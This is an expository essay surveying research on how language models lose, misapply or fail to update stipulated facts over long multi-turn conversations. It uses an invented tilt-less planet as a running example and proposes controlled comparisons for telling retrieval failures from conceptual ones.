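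*GraphNIAH* (2026) used much longer inputs to test reasoning about networks of real-world facts. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a decline that could be due to chance but is large enough to matter if it is real. Changing the type of filler had no obvious effect on either model. The shortest inputs had 200,000 tokens, so the results can't show how much accuracy the models lost below that length.

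### Why longer transcripts collect rivals

Experiments can separate length from competition, but ordinary conversations rarely do. In Liu's competing texts, each added statement had a 1 in 51 chance of being about the river, so longer texts contained more rivals. If rivals turn up independently and a text contains m of them on average, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−m).

At 512 tokens, m was 0.8, which gives a 55% chance of at least one rival. At 2,048 tokens, m was 3.2 and the chance was 96%.

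An interrogation stays on one subject, so it also accumulates remarks that the model could mistake for the stipulation. If one turn in ten contains such a remark, the chance of at least one is 63% after 10 turns and 98% after 40. These remarks can come from the model's own answers as easily as from the questioner.

Even when no other statement directly competes with the needed one, a longer text is more likely to contain a close match by chance. Ghaffari and colleagues analysed a simple model of attention in which the other statements' scores vary randomly around an average with standard deviation σ. The highest of N such scores grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N), so going from 100 statements to 10,000 raises it by about 1.3σ. The needed statement's score must rise by the same amount to keep the same lead.

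Two digressions of equal length can therefore carry different risks. Ten turns about the planet's tides lengthen the transcript, and the studies of reasoning suggest that this could lead some models to check their answer about summer less thoroughly. Ten turns comparing the planet with Earth add the same length but also mention Earth's tilt of 23 degrees, so the model may check its answer carefully and still start from the wrong tilt.

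## What changes when the long text is a conversation?

In most of the tests described so far, the surrounding text came from Paul Graham, Balzac, Shakespeare or a computer program. In an interrogation, the model writes most of it. Its answers make up 87% of the planet transcript, and nearly all of them are about seasons, orbits and climates, so they resemble the stipulation far more than an essay on startups does. Some of them may also be wrong.

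Models do much worse when they receive a task in pieces over several turns than when they get it all at once, even if the conversation is short. Their own earlier answers cause some of this loss. Performance drops much less on questions that don't depend on anything earlier in the conversation.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 test items into pieces. The items came from six areas, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one item, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60 ready. In the conversational version, a language model simulates the user, starting with the question of how long Jay needs and then adding at most one fact per turn. If the melting comes up last, a tested model that answers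 one turn too early will get three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average performance was 39% lower when a task came in pieces over several turns than when the model received the original task in one message. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, performance stayed at 95.1% of the original level, so splitting up the task lost little information. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no better than the others at avoiding the drop in performance.

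Laban and colleagues ran each item ten times per condition and scored every run from 0 to 100. This allowed them to separate two possible reasons for a lower average:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude is how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Spreading a task over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs on the same item were about 50 points apart.

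These measures are coarse for tasks scored as right or wrong. A model that succeeds in only two of ten runs still gets an aptitude of 100. Still, the results show that models often solved an item in one conversation and failed it in another that contained the same facts. A model that gives the wrong summers at turn 40 might have given the right ones in another run of the same interrogation.

Minimizing the randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't solve this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o had an unreliability of 2.8 on tasks given in one message and about 30 on tasks spread over turns. Commercial models still vary slightly at that setting, and a small difference in an early answer can change all the later ones.

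### Large losses in short conversations

The example conversations had five or six pieces. Most models were limited to 1,000 tokens per answer, so a six-turn conversation would contain at most about 6,000 tokens of answers. The planet transcript passes that length during turn 14. Only one of the six tasks, summarising a set of documents, involved tens of thousands of tokens.

Laban and colleagues also divided 31 items into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and dividing the items further made little difference. A long-context effect should have grown with the number of turns. We therefore can't use the 39% figure to estimate how much accuracy a model loses between turn 4 and turn 40.

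The model's behavior in the early turns seems to matter more. In the programming and mathematics conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since some items may invite early answers and also be harder. But a model that answers too early has to guess the missing facts, and its guesses stay in the context when the real facts arrive. Answers also tended to grow longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written in response to a single message.

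Two further experiments tested whether repeating the user's information helps. In the first, called RECAP, the user restated all the pieces in one final message. In the second, SNOWBALL, the user restated all the earlier pieces at every turn. These are the average scores on four tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
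| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, restated at the end (RECAP) | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, restated at every turn (SNOWBALL) | 61.8 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered about half of the loss (44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o). SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%.

The final RECAP message contains essentially the same information as the single message in the second row, but the scores are 14 to 18 points lower. The main difference is the conversation that precedes it. The model had every fact right next to the question, so it can't have failed to find a distant one, and something in the earlier conversation must have interfered. A questioner who restates a stipulation late in an interrogation may therefore still get a worse answer than in a new conversation.

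Questions in an interrogation are usually complete when asked, unlike those of the simulated user in these conversations, who left out facts that the model needed. Laban and colleagues also tried a task without this problem, in which the model translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. The risk in an interrogation is greatest when a later turn adds to or changes something that the model has already started to answer. For example, a questioner might ask about an invented planet's climate at turn 2 and set its tilt only at turn 3, when the model may already have written several paragraphs that assume a tilt like Earth's.

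*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) later reported the same kind of loss for questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can search for documents. But *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on mathematics problems. The smallest model, however, became worse at problems given in one message. A questioner can't normally tell whether a commercial model has had such training.

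### Replacing the model's own answers

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model's earlier answers cause the trouble, using nearly the same tasks with five models, including newer ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, spreading a task over several turns lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

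The researchers then replaced every model answer before the last one in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

This change also shortened the context, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Li and colleagues repeated the replacement word until each answer had as many words as the original. Across 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and by 0.068 with the long ones, so the harm must have come from what the earlier answers contained rather than their length.

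The average gain of 0.027 is small compared with the losses of 0.137 to 0.224, but it is a net figure, because removing an answer also removes anything useful in it. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the later requests build on a program the model has already written. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149. Some models may handle a history of identical one-word replies badly because it is unusual.

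Li and colleagues also replaced one answer at a time, in a procedure they call Turn Surgery, and had the model answer the same later user messages again after each replacement. They selected conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task in one message. Replacing a single answer was enough to produce a correct result in 76 of the 157 selected failures on right-or-wrong tasks (48.4%).

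That percentage probably overstates the influence of individual answers. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and counted the conversation as reversed if any of them worked. If rerunning a failed conversation unchanged succeeded 5% of the time, six reruns would produce at least one success 26% of the time. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest interventions twice more, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, so most of the strong effects weren't due to chance.

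About 58% of the replacements left the score unchanged, 32% raised it and 11% lowered it. An answer's distance from the final question made almost no difference to whether replacing it helped. A questioner therefore can't assume that a mistake has lost its influence because the conversation has moved on, although the test used short conversations and the result may not hold over forty turns.

### Context pollution in real chats

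Simulated users give out facts in an artificial way, so it helps to compare them with real ones. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer the user messages in 150 real chats and looked for what they call context pollution, in which errors, invented facts or habits of style carry over from a model's earlier answers into later ones. In one example, a user asks for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later writes "use t-SNE instead". The model switches methods but keeps a setting from the UMAP version, which introduces a bug.

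Researchers distinguish five ways a model's earlier answers can pollute its later ones. The most common was intent override, in which the model follows an assumption or task from an earlier answer and ignores the user's latest instruction. In the others, the model carries over faulty code, false facts, reasoning habits or formulas. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 14.3% of GPT-5.2's answers as polluted, and 39.3% of the chats contained at least one flagged answer.

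The planet in the interrogation has no axial tilt, so the Sun stays on the horizon at its poles all year. If the model mistakenly writes at turn 10 that the poles have six months of darkness, it may treat this as fact at turn 30. The questioner would then see several wrong answers caused by one mistake, and could easily count them as separate signs of misunderstanding.

Huang and colleagues tested whether length could explain the pollution by replacing GPT-5.2's earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 flagged cases of the three most common types disappeared. This agrees with the length control in the Turn Surgery study, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because an answer counts as polluted only if it carries something over from an earlier answer, and the unrelated text left almost nothing to carry over. The test also doesn't show that the new answers were right.

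When the researchers replaced each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary, new answers were often as good as with the full history, and the context was about eight times shorter. With full answers in the context, models tended to go over what they had already written instead of addressing the new question. Deleting the entire history, including the user's messages, clearly made answers worse.

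### Questions that need nothing from the transcript

In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) found much less harm from conversation when the final question was self-contained. They put 999 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions to three small models, Phi-4-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which could also answer "I don't know". Each question came either at the start of a conversation or as the 6th, 11th, 16th or 21st turn.

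The researchers varied what came before the question. One version, which they call semantic, was much like an interrogation. Before asking whether ethanol takes more energy to make than it produces, the user asked for an overview of renewable energy, an explanation of biofuels, and something that biofuels are often confused with. Another version contained only procedural requests, such as asking the model to confirm that it would read the question carefully. The third used invented terms, and the fourth combined invented terms with pressure towards the wrong answer.

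For Phi-4-mini, accuracy rose with conversation length in all four versions. DeepSeek-7B improved in three and showed no significant change under pressure. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better after related questions than with no prior conversation, and this advantage didn't shrink over 21 turns. But under pressure, it became less accurate as the conversation grew and answered "I don't know" less often. A questioner who keeps hinting at a wrong answer can therefore cause an error that looks like a confident misunderstanding.

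Some of the improvement may have little to do with knowledge. Without any conversation, DeepSeek-7B got 14% of the questions right, well below chance, because it answered "I don't know" to 42% and got the other 44% wrong. It gained most from the procedural requests, several of which explain how to answer. The related questions asked for single sentences and short lists, so 21 turns of them contained far fewer tokens than 21 turns about the planet.

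Even so, the results suggest that not every added turn makes a model worse. Talking about a subject can help a model answer a further question about it. The results also fit the translation result, since in both cases the model could do the latest task without combining facts from different turns. If a model explains axial tilt wrongly at turn 40 of a conversation without misleading hints, the conversation's length is a weak explanation for the error.

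### When an answer has changed

When a questioner revises a stipulation, as in the earlier example where the tilt changes to 10 degrees at turn 25, the old value stays in the transcript and can disrupt recall of the new one. Psychologists call this proactive interference. When newer information disrupts recall of older information, they call it retroactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, illustrate the problem with a patient's blood pressure, which is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The last reading is the current value. In their test, a model reads a stream of such updates for up to 46 categories and then has to give the latest value of each. Unlike in the previous section's test with many codes for the same river, the order of the updates determines a single right answer.

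Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mainly values that later updates had replaced. Length alone couldn't explain this. With the input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report 2 of the 46 categories, but less than 5% accurate when it had to report all of them. Instructions to ignore earlier values helped only slightly. People also experience this kind of interference, but their recall usually levels off after a certain number of updates.

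In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value or the latest one. All 39 resisted interference better when asked for the first value. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3%. Of the wrong answers, 56% were earlier values from the same category, and almost none were invented.

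If the decline between those two points is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, average accuracy with n values is about

94 − 45.5 × log₁₀(n / 3),

or 80% with 6 values and 70% with 10. An interrogation rarely changes a condition more than once or twice, and it doesn't ask for 46 values at once, so the risk from a single revision should be smaller than these figures suggest. In another respect an interrogation is harder, because the question about summer doesn't ask for the current tilt.

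The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as good with latest values as with first ones, while OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models for first values but 35th for latest values. A model like o1 might keep the original stipulation for forty turns and still miss its revision. Recent text did have an advantage in *HELMET*, but there the needed item didn't have to compete with dozens of older versions of itself. Of the two interference studies, Wang and Sun's found that larger models resist old values better, while Chattaraj and Raj's found no reliable relationship with size.

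The same thing can happen when the model changes its own answer. Suppose it writes at turn 5 that summers in the planet's two hemispheres are half a year apart, and repeats this at turns 7, 9 and 12. The questioner objects at turn 14, and the model correctly concludes that both hemispheres have summer at the same time. At turn 40, the context still contains four statements of the old answer and one of the new. If all five matched the model's query equally well, the old answer would receive four times as much attention as the new one.

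If the model then returns to the old answer, the questioner may conclude that it never understood the correction and only agreed to be polite. Interference from the four old statements could also produce that answer. Such interference makes repeated mistakes more harmful than single ones. A correction at turn 6 would have left only one wrong statement to compete with the right one.

### Corrections that models acknowledge but do not apply

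A correction can fail even when it is recent and the model has clearly acknowledged it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that is helping to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review" and assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant accepts this and adds some causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

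Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short dialogues of this kind. They measured separately how often a model acknowledged the correction and how often it revised its work:

| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Programming | 93.5% | 86.4% |

In programming, the models acknowledged the correction more often than they revised the work. The difference was 7.1 percentage points, so in at least 7.1% of cases they acknowledged the correction without acting on it. In writing, they revised more often than they acknowledged, so they often made the change without mentioning it. Acknowledgement is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has revised its work. The researchers suggest that programs are harder to correct because an early assumption affects many connected parts,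 while a writer can change a sentence on its own.

The order of the information also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues don't rule out a simple order effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models tested, also judged the answers.

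In a small additional test, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no traces of the old interpretation. This worked better than the notes in the blood-pressure type of test, perhaps because the model had only one old interpretation to discard instead of a long series of values. Most attempts still failed, even without the old assumption.

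Replacing the dialogue with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also left more traces of the old interpretation. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as if the user had already settled it. When a chat system compacts a long interrogation, the summary could therefore state a tentative remark, such as "suppose for now that the planet has no moon", as fact.

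Newer models also have trouble with changing requests. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a simulated user revises details or switches to another task during the conversation. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, did substantially worse than when given the same problems in a single message, losing up to about 30% of their original accuracy. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations in which the user asked for a program and then for changes to it. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost a function that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. For five of the six models, the largest losses came at the second or third turn, which again suggests that length is not the main cause.

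The parts of an explanation also depend on one another, so a late correction to the planet's tilt may affect an explanation much as a changed requirement affects a program. With a tilt of 10 degrees, the two hemispheres no longer receive the same sunlight on every date. A model might begin its answer at turn 26 with "Understood, the tilt is now 10 degrees", add a sentence about the Sun's changing height, and still state that the hemispheres have identical seasons. Repeating the new condition correctly and then contradicting it matches the pattern of a use failure, although the condition is only one turn old.

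## How can a retrieval failure be told from a conceptual one?

Suppose a model is told that a planet has no axial tilt, but at turn 40 it says the planet has summers like Earth's. The model may have lost the stipulation, failed to apply it, or never understood what it implies. The questioner can distinguish these causes by repeating the question and changing one thing at a time. For example, if the model answers correctly when given only the stipulation and the question, it can work out the seasons, and something about the rest of the transcript interfered.

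### Five versions of the same question

| Version | What the model receives before the question |
| --- | --- |
| Full transcript | All 39 earlier turns |
| Fresh context | Only the stipulation, in the questioner's original words |
| Restated | All 39 turns, then the stipulation again |
| Recited | All 39 turns, then a request to list the planet's conditions and the model's reply |
| Neutral filler | The stipulation at turn 3, with unrelated conversation of the same length in place of the other turns |

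Each version needs its own copy of the conversation. If the questioner asked all five in a row, the model's first answer would be in the context for the other four. The question also has to name the invented planet every time. After 36 turns about the history of printing, a bare "When does summer fall in each hemisphere?" sounds like a question about Earth, so an answer about Earth wouldn't show that the model had lost any information about the invented planet.

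The fresh context and the recitation are enough to sort most errors:

| Full transcript | Fresh context | Recited | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Any result | Conceptual failure |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong conditions | Retrieval failure |
| Wrong | Right | Right conditions, wrong answer | Use failure |
| Wrong | Right | Right conditions, right answer | Use failure, or a lookup that happens only on request |
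| Right | Wrong | Any result | Copying, other help from the transcript, or chance |

The fourth row is ambiguous. The error is a use failure by definition, but the model may not have retrieved the stipulation until someone asked for it. The result in the first row can also occur when the stipulation has been lost.

Comparing the other two versions helps to find the cause. If the model succeeds with neutral filler but fails in the full transcript, something in the transcript's content is causing the failure, perhaps a competing statement about Earth's 23 degrees or a mistake in one of the model's own answers. If it fails in both, length or distance is enough to produce the error. The filler should be ordinary prose, since long runs of spaces and masked text cause errors of their own.

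If the model succeeds when the questioner restates the stipulation, it can apply the stipulation in a long context as long as it appears next to the question. If the model still fails, the surrounding text is affecting it in some way besides hiding the stipulation, so the failure isn't evidence of a conceptual one. In the RECAP experiment, for example, restating everything recovered only about half of the loss. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that repeating a task at the end of the input fully made up for a bad position at 8,000 tokens but worked less well at 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, the model MiMo-v2-Flash was 96% accurate on tasks at the end of the input and 8% accurate on tasks in the middle.

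### What the controls give away

Restating the stipulation also tells the model that tilt matters. Understanding seasons includes knowing that they depend on a planet's tilt and orbit, not on its moons. A model without that knowledge might still answer the restated question correctly by using whatever the questioner just mentioned. The fresh context has the same weakness, because a condition given on its own is obviously relevant to the question.

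Giving several conditions at once makes the test fairer. The questioner could restate that the planet has no axial tilt, a strongly elliptical orbit, no moon and a 30-hour day, and use the same list in the fresh context. The questioner could also try restating only an irrelevant condition, such as the missing moon. If accuracy rises just as much, the model probably needed only a reminder that the planet isn't Earth.

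Asking the model to recite the conditions also changes the task. "What did we agree about the axis?" gives a strong hint, so the request should cover all the conditions, although some models are worse at finding everything than at finding one thing. A correct recitation then puts the stipulation right next to the question, much as restating it would. This is how the recite-then-solve method of Du and colleagues can improve answers.

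A model may also state a fact correctly when asked and still fail to retrieve it while reasoning. *RecaLLM* (2026) compared looking up a value directly with looking it up after solving a mathematics problem whose solution determined which value to find. Every model tested was substantially less accurate at lookup after reasoning, although the models still solved the mathematics. They often invented the value even when the researchers supplied the correct key and the exact words leading up to the value. So a model that correctly states "no axial tilt" on request could still fail to retrieve that fact halfway through an explanation of climate.

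The fresh context can also go wrong by leaving out something the question needs or by presenting it too helpfully. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tested models on invented case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and on the structured facts from which the files had been written. Average accuracy was 14.8% with the files and 54.2% with the structured facts. But the structured version also spelled out which conclusions depended on which evidence, so some of the gain came from better organisation. On simple questions about times and order, the best score fell from 35.3% with the files to 23.5% with the structured facts, which lacked some details that the prose contained. Copying the stipulation word for word avoids both problems. If the planet's elliptical orbit came up in a separate turn, the fresh context has to include that as well.

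### A worked example with invented scores

One planet can't show how often each kind of failure occurs, so the questioner could write 100 parallel items, each with its own planet, an early stipulation and a late question for which the usual answer about Earth is wrong. For example, one planet might always keep the same side towards its star, and the question might be when the Sun sets in a certain city. The questioner should first try each question without its stipulation. If the model still answers correctly, that item can't test whether the model used the stipulation.

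All the scores in this example are invented:

| Version | Correct out of 100 | Corrected errors from the full transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | 58 | – |
| Fresh context | 91 | 35 of 42 |
| Restated | 84 | 27 of 42 |
| Recited | 70 | 13 of 42 |
| Neutral filler | 85 | 28 of 42 |

The model gets 42 items wrong in the full transcript. Seven of these are also wrong in the fresh context, so they are conceptual failures. For the other 35, the questioner looks at what the model recites. It gets the conditions wrong in 14 cases and right in 21:

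| Kind of failure | Errors | Right when restated | Right after reciting | Right with neutral filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 14 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Use | 21 | 15 | 13 | 16 |

Of the model's errors on 42 of the 100 planets, 7 are conceptual, 14 are retrieval failures and 21 are use failures, so a questioner who took all 42 as misunderstandings would be wrong about 35 of them. Thirteen of the use failures disappear after the recitation. These are ambiguous, because the model may never have looked up the stipulation. If it didn't, retrieval would account for 27 of the 42 errors instead of 14.

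Comparing the totals also separates the causes of the loss. Accuracy is 6 points lower with the neutral filler than in the fresh context because of the added length. It falls another 27 points with the full transcript because of what the transcript contains. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) uses similar subtraction for scientific questions. It gives a model increasing help in separate runs, up to the clean evidence, and then adds distracting documents. The differences between the scores estimate how much the model loses through missing knowledge, poor retrieval and noise.

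### How much could be chance?

The same model can answer the same question differently in two runs. Suppose it gets an item right 70% of the time, with or without the transcript. If the questioner runs each version once, the chance that the model fails with the transcript and succeeds in the fresh context is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Among 100 such items, the questioner would find about 21 apparent retrieval or use failures, even though the transcript didn't lower the model's accuracy.

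Repeated sampling reduces this problem. If the model answers the planet question correctly in 2 of 10 runs with the full transcript and 9 of 10 in the fresh context, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 180 such comparisons. But rerunning only the last answer keeps the transcript fixed, and another run of the interrogation might have produced different mistakes. Repeated sampling can also be expensive, since ten runs of each of the four long versions use about 720,000 input tokens per item.

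With 100 items, the natural test is McNemar's, which compares two versions item by item. It ignores the items on which both versions succeed or both fail. Let b be the number of items that are right only in the fresh context and c the number that are right only in the full transcript. If the transcript made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. When c is the smaller number and n = b + c, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

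p = 2 × (number of ways to choose at most c items from n) / 2ⁿ.

In the invented data, b is 35 and c is 2, so p is about 1 in 100 million. The difference between the fresh context (91) and the restated version (84) is less clear. If 9 items are right only in the fresh context and 2 only in the restated version, p is 0.065, and a hundred items are too few to be confident that the transcript still lowers the score when the stipulation is restated next to the question.

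*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied this test to three models on 48 multi-turn tasks. In 34 cases a model succeeded only when it started fresh, without its own earlier replies, and in 5 it succeeded only with the dialogue history. Treating these 39 cases as independent gives a p of about 2 in a million, which overstates the evidence because all the models had the same tasks. The study avoids this problem by testing each model separately. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information at the last turn when its earlier replies were in the context, but answered when they were not.

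For the same reason, ten runs on one planet can't count as ten planets in the test. The questioner can instead take the majority result for each item and compare those results. *Mixing Matters* (2026) likewise recommends comparing long-context results question by question and keeping the distracting text fixed.

### Why studies of conversational memory disagree

Several studies have divided errors in a similar way, and their results look contradictory. Most of them test memory systems, which store a conversation outside the model and search it when a question arrives. The model sees only what the search returns, so a retrieval failure in these studies usually means that the search missed something. In an ordinary interrogation, the whole transcript is in the context, and the model must find the relevant passage itself.

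*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on simulated workplace chats with many participants. It counted an error as a retrieval failure if the search did not return the message with the answer, and as a reasoning failure if it did. Of the questions the chat could answer, 41% to 79% ended in retrieval failures, depending on the system, and 7% to 24% in reasoning failures.

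Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Memory*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined 118 errors on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, and attributed 74.6% to reasoning and 25.4% to retrieval. Typical reasoning errors were putting events in the wrong order and counting things the user had only mentioned.

These percentages have different denominators, since Yang and colleagues counted all questions and Xu and colleagues counted only errors. The 118 errors match the number that Xu and colleagues' own system made with Qwen3-32B, which answered 76.4% of the 500 questions correctly. That system therefore failed at reasoning on about 18% of all questions and at retrieval on about 6%. The reasoning figure is well within the range in *GroupMemBench*, so the two papers differ almost entirely on retrieval.

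The choice of questions explains much of that. Yang and colleagues accepted a question only if a competent search-based system had failed to answer it, and they rewrote easier questions until the system failed. The people in their chats also use different words for the same thing depending on their jobs, which makes searching harder. Xu and colleagues didn't filter their questions this way, and their system collects the 20 most relevant messages before linking them.

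Changing the search method alone can change the proportion of errors that come from retrieval. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, used one model and the same 1,540 questions throughout. With keyword search over the raw conversation, 35.3% of questions had retrieval failures and 5.1% had utilization failures, in which the model had relevant text but still answered wrongly. A better search method reduced retrieval failures to 11.4%, while utilization failures stayed about the same at 6.2%. Retrieval's share of all errors fell from about 87% to 61%, although the model was no better or worse at using the text it received.

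In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient standard for successful retrieval. They asked 300 questions about facts from users' chat histories and checked whether a separate, simple search program could reach the conversation that contained the fact. The program failed to reach it for 7.0% of the questions. The system under test answered 19.7% correctly, and for the remaining 73.3% the conversation was reachable but the system did not answer correctly. Some of the 73.3% would count as retrieval failures in *GroupMemBench*, because the system under test may not have passed the needed sentence to the model.

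Long and colleagues also tested models that had the full history in their context. When they supplied only the evidence for the unsolved questions, accuracy rose from zero to between 80% and 84%. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the new answers instead of the long-context models under test, so the result shows that the questions were answerable, not that the original model could have answered them. A questioner running a fresh-context control has to use the same model, with the same settings, in every version.

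The order of the checks also affects which failures are counted. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) first checked whether the system had stored a fact, then whether it had kept the important details, retrieved them and reasoned correctly. Each error is attributed to the first check that fails, so if a fact is missing, the count leaves out any reasoning error the model would also have made. The paper found few reasoning errors partly because of this order, and its tasks were designed to strain storage and search. The procedure for the planet is biased towards conceptual failures instead, because it checks the concept first.

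| Study | Percentages are of | Not retrieved | Retrieved or reachable, but answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Answerable questions | 41–79% | 7–24% |
| Yuan and colleagues | All questions | 11–46% | 4–8% |
| Long and colleagues | 300 selected questions | 7% | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues | 118 errors | 25% | 75% |

None of the figures in the last column separates use failures from conceptual ones. Xu and colleagues come closest, because they also tested the models with only the evidence annotators had marked as necessary, a few hundred tokens per question. Qwen3-32B scored 81.8% with this evidence and 55.2% with the full history. If it also missed every question with the full history that it missed with the evidence alone, about 41% of its full-history errors were conceptual and the other 59% came from the long context. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.2% with the full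 history, better than Qwen3-32B with only the evidence, so the division depends heavily on the model.

How much the structured facts help also depends on the question. In *RECON*, they raised the best score on conflicting sources from 27.8% to 88.9%, but the best score on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, rose only from 23.5% to 41.2%. The planet question is counterfactual, so a weak model might fail it even in a perfect fresh context.

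### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) ran the closest match to the planet question in *Know It, Act on It*. They put 1,000 personal preferences and needs into simulated chat histories and tested each one twice. For example, if a user had mentioned a pollen allergy, the model had to say in the "Know" test whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In the "Act" test, it had to suggest a location and packing list for a spring picnic, and the request didn't mention the allergy. The tests ran in separate sessions, so the first could not serve as a reminder for the second.

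When users had stated their preferences openly, GPT-4o passed 99.0% of the Know tests but acted on only 37.9% of the preferences it had recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash passed 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. Both models had the whole history in context, so neither had to rely on a search program. The failures were mostly in using the preferences rather than recalling them, which suggests that a model can recall a stipulation almost perfectly and still often fail to apply it when a later question doesn't mention it.

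Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which a memory system called Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. In one run they added the original chat passage to the Act question, and in another they added the preference itself in a plain sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy". Researchers call these oracle conditions because they supply what a perfect search would have found.

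If the passage was enough to produce a suitable answer, the researchers counted the case as a retrieval failure (30.7%). If only the plain sentence was enough, they counted it as a comprehension failure (53.0%), because the model had failed to extract the preference from the passage. If neither was enough, they counted it as an application failure (16.2%).

In all 722 cases the system could state the preference when asked, yet in 30.7% of them the missing passage explained the failure. The system retrieves a user's allergy when asked about allergies, but may not when asked about a picnic. It is similarly unclear whether the failure was one of retrieval or of concept in the 13 invented items that the model got right after reciting the conditions. The 30.7% may be somewhat too high, because Feng and colleagues didn't report rerunning the original Act question unchanged, and some failures might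 have disappeared on a rerun.

The comprehension failures made up 34.8% of cases when the user had stated the preference openly and 69.6% when it had appeared in passing, for example in an email the user wanted polished. A stipulation that the questioner states in its own sentence at turn 3 should therefore be easier to use than one mentioned within a long message about something else.

The application failures are closest to conceptual ones, but a question about a picnic has no single correct answer. Another language model judged whether the response took the allergy into account better than one written without any memory. A question with a definite answer, such as when summer falls, leaves less room for dispute.

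### Looking inside the model

When an open-weight model gives a wrong answer, researchers can also check whether its activations contain the needed information. They do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from those activations.

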